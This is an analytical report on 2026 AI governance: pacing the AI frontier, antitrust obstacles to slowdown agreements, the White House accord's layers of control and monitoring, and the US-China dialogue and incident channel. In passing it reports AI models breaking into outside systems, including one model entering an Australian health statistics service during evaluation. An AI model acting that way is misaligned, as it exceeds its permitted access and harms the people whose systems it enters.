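Amodei accepts that labs in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The arithmetic is stricter than it may seem. Suppose they slow to a fraction s of their full speed, while Chinese labs that are L months behind keep going at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up after L/(1 − s) months, and by then the slower labs have delayed their own progress by

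(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L months.

The total delay is therefore the same whether the labs stop completely or slow down slightly. Finke estimates the lead at seven months, so the delay would be about that long, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. The labs could gain more time if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because those developers would then slow down too. Better security at American labs could have a similar effect.

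### Who endorsed pacing and who promised anything

Three rivals responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk quoted the essay about an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

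Altman also called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same, with more details to follow. The other two endorsed the essay without announcing any change at their own companies.

| Lab | Position on September 12 | New promise that day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Agreed on the need for pacing | Matching access for evaluators |
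| Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Agreed with Amodei | None |
| Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | None |

Berkowitz overstates what industry leaders did that day by saying they "vowed to limit themselves." None of them named a speed, or a model that their company would delay. Berkowitz does caution that the labs had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

Altman announced one costly decision that day. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The decision may reduce the pressure on OpenAI to grow quickly, but the company can reverse it at any time, and it does not depend on what other labs do.

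### Trump's response

ABC News listed pushback from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a different kind of agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

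- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of all these teams.

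The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these measures law later, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

The accord's outside checks are weaker than those Amodei proposed. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company designs the controls and decides their purpose, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed. The accord also does not require the auditor to work inside the company.

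A company's managers can also ignore its internal team. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that receives such warnings directly might help.

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start." Unlike the promises of September 12, the accord included Meta and Nvidia and committed Google and Musk's company to some form of outside review. It did not commit anyone to slow down. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump also turned down appeals to cooperate with China on safety, although the two governments had made some progress at a summit that month.

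### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei's proposal for democratic coordination faces a legal obstacle that a treaty between states would not. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, executives can go to prison, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

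Good intentions are a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose ethics code barred members from competing on price for projects. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

Competitors have also faced charges for slowing down a technology. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. A court might be more sympathetic to the labs, because they would be delaying a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it, but they could not rely on that.

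The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Courts often accept common safety standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, so they would probably allow an agreement to run the same tests before release. A shared limit on how fast models may improve looks much more like a restriction on output.

American regulators have even pursued companies for publicly inviting a rival to collude. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks its chief executive made about prices on a call with investors. An executive who publicly offered to slow down if two named rivals did the same might take a similar risk. One advantage of asking Washington for new rules instead is that doing so is generally legal.

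Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors legally discuss safety. Constantin reports that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Such a waiver might not cover an agreement on speed that came out of the talks.

The Justice Department can already state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a proposed arrangement under antitrust law, although private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Such an agreement would require more government involvement than Amodei requested, but it would also give the public some protection if the talks strayed into prices or customers.

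#### The position in the European Union

European law is at least as strict. The EU's basic treaty forbids agreements that limit or control "technical development." In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

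The treaty exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. A slowdown would be awkward to defend on that ground, though the labs could argue that safer progress is better. They would also have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualified, and defend that judgment if the Commission later disagreed. Constantin explains that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only safe harbor it has created since for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability.

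An American waiver would therefore not be enough for labs that sell their models in Europe. As of September 12, nobody had asked the Commission for clearance.

#### What has happened to the request

The US government does not appear to have granted the waiver by early December 2026. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of evaluators, internal controls and a company's decision to delay its own model, but less true of a shared limit on speed.

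The White House accord gave the labs political support for regular meetings about standards. The president's signature did not change antitrust law, however, and a later administration could take a different view of what the companies discussed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) opposed the exemption altogether and called the request "a ruse."

By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not agreed among themselves to restrict output.

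### Does pacing protect the leading labs?

Others besides Hanley and Rao suspect the labs' motives. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent argued that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat," meaning that it protects the companies already at the frontier. He also pointed to Anthropic's long record of publicizing AI's dangers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favor.

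Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had not postponed the sale despite its worries. Karpf argues that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself, whatever its leaders believe.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. He also argues that good practices spread between companies in what he calls a "race to the top." He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice.

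The September 12 endorsements are some evidence against the charge, since they came from Anthropic's competitors. Musk and Altman would have had good reason to oppose a slowdown that mainly protected Anthropic's position. But they could have expected it to benefit all the largest labs at the expense of smaller ones.

Whether the leading labs would gain depends on the rule. Suppose evaluators and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. A lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Applying the requirements only to developers at or near the frontier would avoid most of the harm to start-ups.

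A speed limit can also favor the leader. If every lab slows down by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, much as the Washington Naval Treaty locked in the order of the great navies. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy instead lets a lab that is behind go at full speed until it catches up. A leader that accepted such a rule would have a better answer to its critics, because it would give up its advantage over rivals. Letting rivals catch up would not increase the risk to the public as long as the danger depended only on the frontier.

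### How to measure a slowdown

To limit the speed of progress, the labs would also need a way to measure it. Counting the computation used in training would miss the gains from better algorithms, so they would have to measure what their models can do. That is harder to agree on, because a model may be far ahead at programming and only slightly ahead at biology. A lab could also evade the limit by keeping its best model private, or by improving its models mainly in areas the tests did not cover. Evaluators inside the lab could look for both.

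### Two labs withhold what they found

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed restraint on a narrower matter. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic 2026), they announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" methods that the US government recommends.

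OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the government about the cryptography flaws and agreed with officials on how much to reveal and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both labs now limit who can see the findings and are keeping their methods secret. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both are moving their own systems to newer security methods sooner than planned and aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

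This kind of restraint is easier to sustain than pacing because neither lab gives up a product or its competitive position, and both would suffer if criminals learned how to break the cryptography the labs still use. The need for secrecy also shrinks as companies and governments replace their old systems, although someone who has stored old encrypted messages could still read them later.

Secrecy can fail if any party that knows the secret is careless, and it does not stop others from making the same discovery. Two labs found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. The companies acknowledged in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." Their main protection is therefore the early warning, which gives others time to switch, and secrecy is meant to extend that time.

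The government took part throughout. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the labs and the Trump administration coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency had also asked both labs to pause their cryptography research. The labs did not announce a pause, and defended the research as a way to learn what their models can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

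Because the labs did not name the affected algorithms, the arrangement also leaves companies that rely on them unable to judge how urgently to act. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of such flaws is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult. Publishing the details would be dangerous, but a confidential warning to allied governments and the operators of essential systems would reach more of the people at risk.

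### Can labs bind themselves without governments?

The record since 2023 suggests that labs can keep promises that require only small sacrifices compared with the lead they are competing for. They have published frameworks, tested each other's models, given evaluators access and withheld dangerous findings. Concern for their reputation helps labs keep these promises, since researchers choose where to work and business customers want reliable products. Labs that have signed no agreements also face these pressures.

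A lab that slows down may lose the researchers and customers who would otherwise reward it for being careful. In Gan's model, a pledge to slow down fails even if every lab makes it. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic if each lab can quickly see what the others are doing. Evaluators could provide that information, but labs would still need to agree on how to respond to it, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to discuss this.

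Companies normally bind one another with contracts that carry penalties, but a court is unlikely to enforce a contract that illegally restricts competition, so a lab that broke one might pay nothing. Each lab could instead give more power to an independent board or trust that can hold back a model. That would bind the lab's managers without an agreement between rivals, but it would not stop a competitor from going ahead with its own model.

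Sacks's challenge still has some force, because any lab can delay a model it considers dangerous without asking permission. But a lab acting alone cannot ensure that its delay slows progress at the frontier, which is the part of pacing that matters most. Labs therefore need the government to permit an agreement or impose a limit itself.

### Chinese labs

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the original signatories in Seoul, but did not publish a safety framework by the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises about testing and transparency through a Chinese industry association. No American lab was a party to these commitments.

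No Chinese lab is known to have joined the pacing effort of 2026. All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, and Berkowitz found no comparable change of mind in China. Amodei's plan gives Chinese labs little reason to join, since it restricts coordination among companies to democratic countries, and he also wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China.

A Chinese lab could still admit evaluators or publish its own speed limit. But American labs would have trouble checking the promise, and the Chinese government might not allow foreigners the access that METR has sought in the United States. Any agreement that covers labs in both countries would therefore have to go through the American and Chinese governments.

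## The United States–China AI dialogue, October 2025 to December 2026

The American and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after their Geneva meeting of May 2024. They resumed it through their trade talks, with trade and finance officials in the lead. By December 2026, President Trump and President Xi had met three times in one year. They had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

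### Busan and Beijing

The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 to calm the trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of ingredients for fentanyl, drop export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers. The truce gave the presidents a reason to keep meeting, although these promises did not address AI safety.

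In May 2026, Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC during the summit that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

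Neither government wants terrorists to have such models, so both could easily support the aim. But it conflicts with how Chinese labs release many of their best models, which is with open weights. A protocol that dealt only with theft and hacking would not prevent terrorists from downloading those models.

Bessent thought China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". On that reasoning, China's interest should fade as its models catch up. But China would then also have more accidents with its own models to fear.

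Officials described the result of the summit differently. China announced a new AI dialogue between the two governments after the visit, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the presidents agreed to start one. But Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, thought the two sides had agreed only to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Hegseth*. He wanted both guardrails and a continued American advantage, and he acknowledged a "competing tension" between the two.

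### New York and Washington

Bessent sounded less cooperative as the next summit approached. On September 9 he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Eleven days later he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for the eighth round of the countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called the AI part of these talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

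China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the New York exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The governments had used nearly the same words about the Geneva talks, but little came of them. This time, Bessent said, the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue the talks. The experts consulted for the article saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite accusations of AI theft and a general lack of trust.

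Trump, meanwhile, said publicly that he wanted no new rules. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Within hours, Xi spoke beside him at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

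Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports these statements and sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a warning system does not limit what any lab may build, and a president who opposes such limits can still accept a warning system.

At the UN Security Council on September 23, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked governments to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then learn to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China instead started with an alert system between themselves, without the ban or verification.

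### Two names for one dialogue

The presidents did not issue a joint text. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on September 25, and Xinhua published the Chinese government's list of outcomes a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American wording on AI.

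| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next session | By November | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
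| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | No |

The two versions match almost word for word except in the name of the technology, so the officials had probably settled the wording together. The difference in name is odd because, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list refers to "AI" three times and never to "super intelligence".

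The difference is mostly one of wording, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover ordinary models. No joint text exists to settle the argument.

The two governments can use the same phrase when both want to. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published after the Beijing summit, refers to building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and China's September list opens with almost the same phrase. China did not adopt Trump's name for AI, however.

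The two governments also left different things out of their accounts. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned Taiwan in its account of the visit and the White House did not. Each side publishes what serves its interests, so a subject missing from one account may still have been discussed.

### What is known about the incident channel

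Berkowitz reports that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The governments have published its purpose, but in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in their public statements about who would staff it, which incidents they must report or what either side should do after a warning.

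The Geneva talks did not outlast the Biden administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes that mainly to who staffed them. Bessent has spoken for the American side in the new dialogue, and the Chinese commerce ministry says it will follow up through the trade consultations. Those consultations are held often, which should help the dialogue continue. But a warning about a runaway model may come at night and need an answer within hours from people who understand both computer networks and the other country's armed forces. Neither government has said that its trade officials would pass such a warning to anyone else.

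The armed forces may also get their own crisis line. In September the two sides agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to a statement from China's foreign ministry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the statement "light on details". An AI system that broke into a military network would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. If two offices on each side then sent different messages, they could add to the confusion.

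Bessent has described the trigger in two ways. In September he spoke of AI incidents related to national security, so the trigger depended on the harm. In a November 10 speech, summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he spoke of serious incidents involving a nation's own models, so it depended on who made the model.

An accident in June 2026 shows why the choice matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the accident would have involved an American model, but officials could have disagreed about whether it was serious or touched national security.

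The channel is better suited to accidents inside labs than to misuse of open-weight models already in circulation. If a criminal group in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the developer might know nothing about it, and China could not warn the United States if it had not seen the attack either.

### How a warning could prevent a wrong conclusion

The channel's main purpose is to keep either government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a shared idea of how to respond, so either could misread a technical failure.

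A small calculation shows what a warning is worth. Suppose that an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the United States ordered it. Suppose they also believe that the American government would send a warning after 90 percent of real accidents, and would send a false one to disguise 30 percent of deliberate attacks. The chance that the break-in was deliberate then becomes

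- With a warning: (0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5 percent
- Without a warning: (0.3 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75 percent

A warning makes the officials much calmer. They expect to hear about accidents, so they become alarmed if no warning comes. Without any channel, their estimate would have stayed at 30 percent.

So a trusted channel can be dangerous if it fails. The American government cannot warn of an accident that a lab has not noticed or has kept secret. If Chinese officials expected warnings after only half of real accidents, silence would raise their estimate to about 38 percent instead of 75, but a warning would lower it only to about 20. The governments could reduce the problem by telling each other in advance which kinds of incidents they expect to miss, and by requiring their labs to report accidents to them quickly.

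The other weakness is that a government planning an attack can lie. In the example, if it sent a false warning every time, a warning would raise the Chinese estimate slightly, to about 32 percent. Technical evidence, such as the computer addresses the agent used or the time the lab lost control, would make a warning more believable. But a rival could also learn from it how the model works or how to make it fail again.

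### Bessent's aims for the dialogue

In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

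Sharing test methods could benefit both countries. If they used similar tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, each would understand the other's results, and a Chinese lab could adopt an American method without years of work. Some tests are more sensitive because a method for measuring how well a model breaks into computers can also help a developer improve that ability. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information.

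It is less clear what practices would keep human judgment in command. The phrase could mean that a lab's staff approve what its AI agents do, or that military officers approve a strike. China's public summary of the September agreement doesn't list testing or human judgment among the subjects, so these were American expectations.

Chinese experts have asked for similarly modest steps. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow work on clearly shared risks. She suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, simulated AI emergencies, talks about terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Simulations would be particularly useful for the channel because officials would discover disagreements, such as over what counts as a serious incident, before a real emergency.

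Trump's reluctance to add guardrails limits how far Bessent can go. When the presidents agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A shared test is a guardrail only if a lab has to act when its model fails. Bessent's plan for exchanging methods has no such requirement, which may be why both men found it acceptable.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

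The presidents met again on November 19 for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, not a joint decision. It also reports that Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation.

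It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have served as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks on his return mentions a session of the dialogue. By contrast, the Chinese commerce ministry said that the new Board of Trade had first met by video on November 13.

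Some coverage of Shenzhen suggests a larger result than the official accounts support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and it quotes the phrase without naming a speaker or a document. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Reuters' report of Bessent's interview. BigGo Finance also reports that the presidents did not go into a definition of superintelligence. Without a first-hand source, the phrase is poor evidence that the two countries agreed on rules for AI.

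### Humans in major military action

Bessent described one new result himself. On November 20 he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions, and he counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the promise:

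- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck might violate the first version but not the others. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to react and often cannot wait for a person, so a rule on every decision would forbid a defense that armed forces already use. The presidents therefore more likely meant the narrower reading, if they discussed the details at all.

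| | Lima, November 2024 | Bessent's account of Shenzhen | China's account of Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or major military action | AI in general |
| What humans must have | Control | Involvement | Control |
| Who reported it | Both governments, in nearly the same words | One American official, in an interview | China, as Xi's own proposal |

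Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it includes conventional weapons and perhaps large cyberattacks. It also requires less of the human. Control over a decision includes the power to stop it, but a person may be "involved" just by switching on a system in the morning or approving a list of 200 targets in ten minutes. The first version even refers to decisions that the AI makes.

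A nuclear strike is a major military operation by any definition, so the account at least suggests that Trump accepts the principle Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima. That was uncertain when Trump took office.

China's readout does not confirm the military promise. Bessent's account may still be accurate, because the first Chinese readout from Lima also left out points that appeared in a fuller account a day later. Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with what Bessent said, but Xi has made similar general remarks before, and they do not mention weapons. On November 28, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

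As in Lima, neither side could easily check the other. A unit that waits for human approval may also lose to one that does not, which gives armies a reason to reduce human involvement that nuclear forces mostly lack. A serious promise about conventional war would sometimes require commanders to accept a disadvantage in battle, so it would need more support than a television interview provides.

Bessent insisted that competition had no effect on this subject. He may be right about the decision to start a war, which leaders want to keep for themselves, but once fighting begins, competition affects almost every decision about how much to automate.

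### How rivalry limits the talks

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi had made loosening the chip controls one of his main requests in September, according to Roytburg.

Chip controls had also been a concern during the earlier meetings. During the Beijing summit, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were "not a major topic", according to an account from Fudan University. The next day, Trump at first said the issue "didn't come up", then added that China had chosen not to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip because it wanted to develop its own chips.

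In November, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that China had ordered few of them. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the American government has something valuable to withhold, but it has shown no wish to trade it for promises on safety. If China is choosing not to buy H200s, permission to buy more would be a weak incentive, and only an offer of better chips might interest Xi.

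McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against such an offer in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and thinks that only strict export controls, combined with a narrow dialogue, can change its mind. The argument has some logic, since a country falling behind has more to gain from a pact that slows the leader. But a country under pressure may equally conclude that safety talks are another way to hold it back. China complained in Geneva about American "restrictions and repression", and its government has no obvious reason to see the November rules differently.

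The rules on rented computing power may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Operators of American and allied data centers can identify their customers and cut them off. Chinese labs that lose access to these data centers will rely more on Chinese chips housed in China, where no American inspector can count them. The rules could still be worthwhile if they delay those labs enough to make up for the lost information.

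Commercial and political disputes also take up the leaders' time. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips and could build trust.

The meeting still went ahead, and Xi received Trump at the airport in November 2026, within two days of the new chip rules. In 2024, by contrast, China had suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The dialogue has so far survived friction that might have ended its predecessor, but it has also required much less of either side than a limit on AI would.

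### Trump, Xi and Putin

The two presidents also held a summit with Vladimir Putin of Russia. In a headline accompanying Ng's article, The Straits Times summed up the outcome as "calls for fewer nuclear weapons and world peace", neither of which concerns AI.

The summit is a modest test of what three rival leaders can agree on, because all three can call for fewer nuclear weapons while each waits for the others to cut first. Agreeing on how many each may keep would be much harder, as the naval powers found when they tried to fix a ratio for battleships.

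Russia's consent would matter a great deal where AI and nuclear weapons overlap. After Lima, Russia had still made no promise to keep its nuclear weapons under human control. A three-power version of the Lima sentence would close that gap. It should be easier to agree on than disarmament because it would require no inspectors or weapons cuts, unless Russia wants to avoid any promise that covers its automatic launch system.

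Including Russia makes sense for an agreement on nuclear launches, but it would help much less with frontier AI, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. Russia would give up little by agreeing to limit training, and its agreement would protect few people. Including it would also give a third country a veto, while bringing little additional frontier training under the agreement.

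### Does the dialogue make anyone safer?

Supporters of the dialogue mostly defend it as a way to manage crises. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both sides want to be able to handle a cross-border crisis, and that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, expected limited results but saw a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents as an important starting point. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September looked like an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

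This argument is reasonable. AI agents from American labs have already broken into outside systems by accident, and one may eventually break into a Chinese system. A timely warning could prevent retaliation and takes almost no effort to send. Each country can benefit without trusting the other's intentions in general, as long as it believes the other would rather avoid a war over a mistake.

Others doubt the value of talking at all. Semafor found that the debate did not follow party lines. Even supporters of a channel were wary of trusting China, and some skeptics thought a dialogue could backfire. For example, it could give the public and the labs the false impression that the two governments have the danger under control.

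The simplest objection is that nothing the governments have agreed on slows AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes a dialogue on testing and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development". The September outcomes do not require either country to test a model, delay a release or tell the other about a training run, and under the Chinese text the two sides are to "exchange views".

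Both assessments are right because they concern different dangers. The channel is for managing relations between governments after an accident. It does little to make an accident less likely, and it would not help if the accident were a system that nobody could shut down. In the race models, rivals hold back when each can quickly see what the other is building. An incident alert reveals a capability only after it has caused trouble, so it barely reduces the time rivals take to learn of each other's progress. Advance notice of very large training runs, which Scher and colleagues proposed as an early step toward a treaty, would reduce that time more.

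Officials could still use the incident channel to announce training runs once they have a secure line and agreed terms for describing models. The two governments took four months after the Beijing summit to agree on the line, and they have not yet published any rules for using it.

### The meeting planned for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

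In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include the missing details of the channel. A useful text would only need to name an office in each country, list the incidents that require a warning and set a time limit for sending one. It could also include a version of the promise on military AI that both governments publish. Neither would require a concession on chips. But only the truce has a deadline, so the presidents may well leave the channel for another meeting.

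## How long an agreement of leaders can last, and who is left out

If the American–Chinese dialogue ever produces limits on AI, the limits will protect everyone only as long as those two countries stay well ahead of the rest. More than 190 other countries would have no vote on them.

### How large the lead is

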